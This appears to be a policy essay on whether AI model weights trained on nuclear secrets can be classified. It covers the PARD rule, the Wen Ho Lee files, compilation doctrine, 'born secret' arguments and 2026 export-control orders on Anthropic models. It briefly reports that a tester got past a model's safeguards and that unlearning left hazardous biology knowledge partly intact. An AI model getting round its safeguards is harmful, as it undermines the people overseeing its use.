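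Jin and colleagues tried to move hazardous knowledge into removable experts after models had been trained, and their results show how much the timing matters. They added new experts to Intern-S2, using only the masking rule from selective gradient masking. After they deleted those experts, the model still scored 68.4% on hazardous biology questions, compared with 83.4% for the original. The rule kept new knowledge out of the old experts but did not remove the knowledge already in them. The full method did only slightly better, at 64.3% before any unlearning.

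A laboratory can use a store or an add-on with an existing model, but this only separates secrets the model has not already learned. If the laboratory has already fine-tuned a public model on classified documents, it can go back to the public weights and train an add-on instead, provided it kept the documents and a record of the fine-tuning. If the classified documents were part of the original training, there is no earlier copy without them, and the laboratory would have to train a new model.

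## Can weights be classified when no one can say where the secret is?

Officials can classify an entire set of weights without knowing which part holds the secret, as the US weapons laboratories did with computer output for decades. They have to base the decision on something else, such as where the weights came from or what they reveal as a whole. This approach also restricts harmless material and makes it hard to say when the protection can end.

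### Printouts that nobody could review

In the late 1950s, weapons scientists ran their codes on mainframe computers that printed results by the boxful. Some pages might contain a secret, but there were far too many to review or lock in safes. *Lee Data Constraints Unclear*, an Albuquerque Journal article by Hoffman (2000), describes how the Atomic Energy Commission, the Energy Department's predecessor, responded with a handling rule called "Protect as Restricted Data", or PARD.

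PARD was a rule for handling output that nobody had reviewed, not a classification. *Files in Question in Los Alamos Case Were Reclassified* (Broad, 2000) quotes a 1995 Los Alamos manual that applied the rule to numerical output "not readily recognized as classified or unclassified", because there was so much of it and so little was likely to be secret. Staff had to keep PARD on secure premises, but they could leave it on a desk overnight and didn't have to record its destruction. Bob Clark, a physicist who had worked on weapons codes at Los Alamos, told Hoffman that scientists might fill several boxes a week in the 1960s and 1970s. When boxes in the hallways became a fire hazard, guards began wheeling them away every week to an incinerator.

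The laboratory later extended the rule to computer files. Ray Holmer, an Energy Department official who had managed the security of its classified computers, said the department had meant the rule only for paper. He explained that it existed because staff knew the data were classified but lacked the resources to identify "which specific pieces were classified".

A file of weights poses a similar problem, since it may contain a few secrets among billions of numbers. But with PARD, the laboratories were short of staff. Given enough time, a specialist who knew the program could have worked out what each column of a printout meant. More staff would not solve the problem for weights, because nobody has a method for reading them.

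### The dispute over Lee's files

The files Wen Ho Lee copied at Los Alamos were PARD. The laboratory's computers ranked files by number, with 3 for unclassified, 5 for PARD, 6 for Confidential Restricted Data and 9 for Secret Restricted Data. A prosecution exhibit listed Lee's downloads at level 5. The Secret and Confidential labels in the indictment came from a 1999 review, after investigators had found the files.

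This mattered because 39 of the 59 charges carried a possible life sentence and required prosecutors to prove that Lee took documents "involving or incorporating Restricted Data". Officials told Broad that the review had found many major secrets, and that the earlier label did not change what the files contained. Lee's lawyers answered that anything critical was buried in an almost indecipherable mass of harmless data. They also asked how the laboratory could rate files at five out of nine and then call them the "crown jewels".

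Holmer's account supported both sides. The department treated the files as classified because they came from a classified computer, and would continue to do so until a review proved otherwise. But Holmer also said, "Legally, we can't call it classified until it's undergone a classification review."

Steven Aftergood, a secrecy specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, thought the case might produce the first court ruling on when nuclear secrets are really secret. Lee pleaded guilty to a single charge, and the case ended before trial without a ruling. Prosecutors had experts who could open the files and say what was in them. But if someone stole a set of weights, experts might have only the training records and whatever answers they could get from the model.

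### What took PARD's place

The department wanted to end PARD before Lee's indictment. In August 1999 it tightened the rules and set a deadline of 30 June 2002, which gave the laboratories time to classify their old data and copy it to compact discs or similar media. A Los Alamos spokesman said in 2000 that nobody had created new PARD in years. Robert Henson, a former weapons designer, told Broad that the category should be abolished because it was an attempt to combine high secrecy with relative openness.

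It is unclear whether the laboratories met the deadline, but the current regulation in the eCFR handles the same problem more strictly. The holder of matter that may contain Restricted Data must mark it as a working paper and protect it at the highest classification level and category it could contain until it is reviewed. A derivative classifier must review it before it leaves the group that produced it or goes into permanent files. If neither happens, the review is due once the holder has kept it for more than 180 days since it was created or last changed.

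The working-paper rule would suit newly trained weights for a while. A laboratory could mark the file as a Secret Restricted Data working paper and start using the model at once. After 180 days, a classifier would have to make a final decision about numbers that nobody can read. The rule is meant for drafts that will eventually be finished, and a model may never be. If the laboratory retrained it every few months, each change would restart the 180 days, and the review might never come due.

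When the three nuclear laboratories train a model jointly, they send weights to one another after each round, and a file that leaves its "originating activity" needs review. The regulation defines that term broadly enough to include a working group, so the laboratories could perhaps argue that the weights never leave the originating activity.

### A puzzle and its key piece

Working-paper status only postpones the decision. The closest existing rules for a final decision cover information that is secret only in combination. Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee, explains the reasoning behind them in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991). The report illustrates the Keystone Principle with a classified picture cut into puzzle pieces. At least one piece must be classified, or anyone could collect them all and reassemble the picture. The classifier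 therefore has to find and protect the key piece or pieces.

Quist goes further than the department, arguing that a collection should be unclassified if every fact in it is unclassified and the compiler has added nothing of substance. An adversary could gather the same facts, so classifying one copy wastes money and makes the classification system less credible. If releasing one unclassified fact does no damage, Quist reasons, releasing n of them does n × 0 = 0 damage. When a collection does reveal a secret, Quist concludes that someone should already have classified one or more of the individual facts.

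Quist allows for association, in which particular facts make a classified statement when put together. Quist also accepts that a compiler can add something classified, for instance by using expert judgement to pick the reliable values out of many doubtful ones. Hard work that takes no knowledge of the subject does not count as adding something classified.

The arithmetic is the weakest part of the argument because it assumes that the damage from several facts is the sum of the damage from each. Quist's own notes include a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. Nobody had settled whether 23 locations, or 499, should be classified, and no single silo is the key piece. In 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission faced the same difficulty with production records, which revealed little individually but important totals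 when combined. It told classifiers to protect enough records that nobody could work out a total from the rest.

American courts have not been consistent either. In 1976 a court ordered the Defense Department to release a list of unclassified report titles. The department had classified the list because the titles together revealed research trends. In 1982 an appeals court let the Army withhold readiness ratings for all 168 of its major combat units, although an Army regulation had described the rating of a single unit as unclassified.

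The current regulation is looser than Quist's test because it counts a collection's completeness as well as its selection and arrangement. Selection may require the kind of expertise Quist had in mind, but a clerk without that expertise can complete a list.

### Applying the rules to weights

No public guidance applies these rules to weights, so this argument is an inference from their wording. A single weight, say 0.0173, reveals nothing, whatever documents the model learned from. Running the whole model may reveal a classified fact, in which case the Keystone Principle requires some part of the file to be classified. But there may be no key piece to find. Models still work after compression rounds every weight, so the knowledge can hardly depend on the exact value of any one of them.

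Suppose a laboratory cut a file of weights into 100 equal pieces. No piece would reveal the secret by itself, but somebody who had 99 of them might be able to train a replacement for the missing one. The laboratory would have no good reason to protect one piece over another, so it would have to protect all 100, and a reviewer could not sensibly classify anything smaller than the whole file.

Association fits poorly because it requires facts that a reviewer can state, and a weight is not a statement of fact. Compilation fits better because an official can classify a compilation without naming a classified item in it. Nobody may use a compilation as a source for other classification decisions, so a model's answers would each need their own review rather than automatically sharing the model's classification. But the rule refers to "pieces of information", and calling one weight a piece of information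 strains the term.

Officials often would not need the compilation rule to classify weights. If a model outputs a secret, its weights reveal that secret just as a page would, and that should be enough to make the file classified. The rule matters more when a developer trained the model only on unclassified text and officials fear what the combination might reveal.

Quist's objection is also strongest here. Anyone with the same public text and enough computing power could train a similar model, and a developer who collects most of the internet adds no expert judgement about weapons. The computing may be expensive, but expense alone doesn't satisfy Quist's test.

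However, training does more than arrange documents, as the experiment with hidden cities showed. Quist would look for the statement that revealed the city and classify it, but no single statement revealed it, and many different combinations of clues presumably would have. The Atomic Energy Commission's remedy of classifying enough of the clues is little help when the clues are science already in libraries. The regulation also presumes that basic physics, chemistry and engineering are unclassified.

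Officials could then classify the model or decide that the conclusion is no longer worth protecting. When deciding whether new information is Restricted Data, the Director of the Office of Classification considers whether it is "readily apparent to knowledgeable observers", and cannot classify it if there is significant doubt about the need. If widely available models can work out a fact from textbooks, it is harder to argue that the fact still needs protection.

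### Weights that might be secret from birth

In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act may already cover AI models. They rely on *United States v. Progressive*, a 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland had written the article from interviews and publicly available information. The government argued that the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another", and a judge temporarily blocked publication. By the same reasoning, a model that combines public facts into a weapons secret could be communicating Restricted Data.

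Zhang and Henderson extend the argument to published weights. If people can retrieve nuclear secrets from them, the whole model may be secret from the moment training put the information there, or only the weights "attributable to the nuclear information" may be. Zhang and Henderson suggest that perhaps only the outputs would be secret if a developer keeps the weights private and can prevent the model from revealing secrets.

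The whole-model version follows fairly naturally from the definition of classified matter. It is less clear why a private file's status should depend on a filter. A filter that blocks an answer may stop the developer from communicating a secret, which is what the criminal law punishes, but the file would still contain the secret.

Classifying a private company's model would not be automatic in practice either. After the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy decides to classify it, the department must notify the public through the Federal Register. The notice can omit the details, but if it identified the model, anyone with a copy would learn that it contained something worth extracting. Zhang and Henderson themselves note that the *Progressive* ruling does not bind other courts.

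The narrower version would be more convenient, because a developer could protect some of the weights and release the rest. But it depends on what "attributable" means:

- If it means the weights that changed when the model learned from the relevant text, it covers nearly all of them.
- If it means the weights whose removal stops the model from answering, it may cover very few, as in Eichin and colleagues' tests on memorised passages. But those weights seemed to control recitation in general, and models have backup routes to most facts.
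- If it means the weights an engineer can edit to change the answer, it may cover many different sets, as the editing experiments by Hase and colleagues and by Sadhu and colleagues suggest.

Nothing in the law favors one of these meanings over another. Even if officials settled on one, the chosen weights would differ from a classified paragraph because they would reveal nothing on their own. Further training might also restore much of the knowledge to the model after they were removed, as happened in Jin and colleagues' experiments.

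Attribution does work when a laboratory starts from a public model and keeps good records. It can subtract the public weights from the fine-tuned ones, and the difference is everything that training on its classified documents added. The public model can stay public. But ordinary fine-tuning changes almost every weight, so the difference is a file as long as the model, and the laboratory would have to protect the whole fine-tuned version. If it instead freezes the public model and trains an add-on, the file is much smaller. In both cases, the laboratory can tell which numbers to protect because it knows how it trained the model, and it doesn't need to interpret any of them.

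### Marking a model by its origins

Officials could classify weights by provenance alone, assigning the highest level and category found among the training documents. This would be quick, and two clerks with the same training log would reach the same answer. But provenance records what a model was exposed to, which can differ from what it learned. The rule would classify a model as Secret if it trained on a Secret report but retained nothing, while leaving unclassified a model that worked out the same fact from textbooks.

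A compiled program looks like a good precedent for weights. A compiler translates readable source code into object code, the numbers that the computer executes. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, releasing controlled source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export, but releasing object code does not, even though engineers can recover source code from it with effort.

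A classifier can review a program's source code instead of reading its object code, then have a programmer recompile the source and check that the result matches the object file. A compiler adds no physics, so if the source contains no secrets, the object code should contain none. To remove a sensitive routine, a programmer deletes it from the source, repairs anything that depended on it, and recompiles.

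The training documents are the nearest thing a model has to source code, but reading them is not enough to clear the model, because it may contain conclusions that appear in none of them. Removing a document means training again, which can be very expensive, and small rounding differences may prevent an exact match with the original weights. The comparison with source code is more useful as a reason for caution, since it is reasonable to protect a program or model built from secret material until someone shows that it doesn't need protection.

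In *The Collection Fallacy*, Feldman describes the difficulties that a similar rule causes for intelligence agencies. Under interim guidance from November 2024, an agency that buys a commercial model does not count as having "collected" the personal data in its training text. But if the agency trains the model further on protected data about Americans, it must follow the usual rules on querying, retaining and sharing those data. Feldman argues that these rules make sense only for records that staff can find and delete, so cautious agencies will avoid training models themselves and buy commercial ones that they can't inspect. Feldman recommends rules that distinguish between storing information and learning from it.

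That distinction may work for privacy, where the main danger is that a model will repeat somebody's personal details. It would not work for Restricted Data, because a model that had learned how a weapon works would contain the information the law protects even if it had not stored a sentence of any document.

It is also unclear whether the regulation lets a classifier rely on provenance. A derivative classifier must use a classification guide, a bulletin or a portion-marked source document. The definition of a source document covers classified information "generated in new form" in another piece of matter, which fits training fairly well. But documents containing Restricted Data do not have to be portion-marked, so many of the training documents might not qualify. The Office of Classification could solve this by adding a guide topic instructing classifiers to mark weights according to their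 training records. Many of its guides are not public, so it may already have done this.

### What it costs to protect the whole file

The most immediate problem is over-classification. The Energy Department's lower clearance, L, allows access to Confidential Restricted Data but not Secret. If a laboratory trained a model on 10,000 Confidential reports and one Secret report, L-cleared staff could not use the model. Users also need a reason to know the specific information they see, and few people could show a need to know everything in a laboratory's archive.

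The weights could be classified higher than any training document. Quist considered a rule in which releasing a Confidential fact does 1 unit of damage and releasing a Secret fact does 100. A collection of 100 different Confidential facts would then be Secret. Quist thought this rule was sound in theory but impossible to apply, because an L-cleared employee who read one report with 60 such facts and another with 50 would then have Secret knowledge. But the regulation allows officials to upgrade a compilation, and a model trained on thousands of reports would be an obvious candidate.

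The classifier cannot safely mark everything high either. Sinkula counts overclassification as misclassification, and the regulation forbids using classification to delay the release of information that does not need protection. But if nobody can find the secret, it is hard to show that the marking is wrong, so it may never be corrected.

There is also no clear way to lower the classification later. The regulation lets classifiers use a source document to raise the level of matter containing Restricted Data but not to lower it, so training records could justify a high marking but not its removal. Lowering it requires a classification guide. The department reviews its guides at least every five years and may declassify some topics. A reviewer can then release the paragraphs of an old report that no longer need protection. Weights could not be released after one topic was declassified, because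 the model may still contain others that are classified. The laboratory would have to wait until every relevant topic was declassified, or train a new model without the documents that were still secret.

This matters little for an obsolete model, but much more if a laboratory builds each new model on the previous one, because every later version would inherit the first one's classification.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify Restricted Data, so officials could classify a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. The copies would remain in circulation, and government laboratories that had built on the model might be holding Restricted Data on unclassified machines.

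Officials could avoid that by declassifying the information, but they would have to be sure, because according to Sinkula, they cannot reclassify Restricted Data after properly declassifying it.

### Controlling a model without classifying it

On 30 March, the Information Security Oversight Office, a part of the National Archives that oversees the handling of National Security Information, issued its first notice of 2026 on using AI with this information. The notice (ISOO, 2026) prohibits agency staff from entering classified information into AI systems connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to anything else not accredited for classified use. It also advises agencies to update their policies and to consult their classification and technology staff before allowing classified information on any AI system.

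The notice also defines several kinds of AI system, including "open" systems, which may change their "internal parameters" in response to new information, and "closed" ones, which stay the same until their developers or administrators change them. ISOO therefore recognises that a system can learn from what people give it, but it does not tell agencies whether the weights of a system that has learned from classified information are classified, or how to mark such a system. Those weights may still be classified, and each agency has to work out the answer from rules written for documents. The notice does not cover Restricted Data, because ISOO relies on the executive order for National Security Information.

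The Commerce Department restricted two entire models without classifying anything. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the order the first enforcement of export controls on access to an AI model. The dispute was about cyberattacks. A tester had got past Fable's safeguards, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the results were.

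According to the Harvard Law Review, the order required a licence for the two models it named, without specifying which outputs were the problem. Nobody had to say where in the weights the dangerous ability was. An export official can thus control a model as a single item, much as a classification official would have to.

The legal difficulty was whether using a model counts as exporting it. Export law covers the release of technology, but someone who sends a prompt receives an answer and never sees the weights. The Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release. Handing over the weights would be a much clearer case of release, as Rozenshtein also argues. The Biden administration wrote a rule putting model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

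The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the government allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5. In a letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, the Commerce Secretary wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place". Commerce then removed the remaining restrictions on both models, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

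Commerce could reverse its decision by letter because it had not declared any information secret. Its order also worked quickly because Anthropic held the only copies and could switch off access. If officials later judged that a published model contained Restricted Data, they would be declaring information secret, and the developer could not switch off access to copies that others already held.

Open weights are also harder to regulate for constitutional reasons. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that recent rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections. An attempt to classify a private developer's weights would probably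 raise the same free-speech question, since the government was also trying to stop a publication in the *Progressive* case.

The government has since introduced an officially voluntary framework for advanced models, though the Center for American Progress, a Washington policy institute, describes it as licensing in all but name. The administration had not published the framework as of October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, includes its coverage of models among the matters that remain unclear. Developers outside the arrangement therefore can't tell whether a model's nuclear knowledge would bring it under the framework, or how anyone would measure that knowledge.
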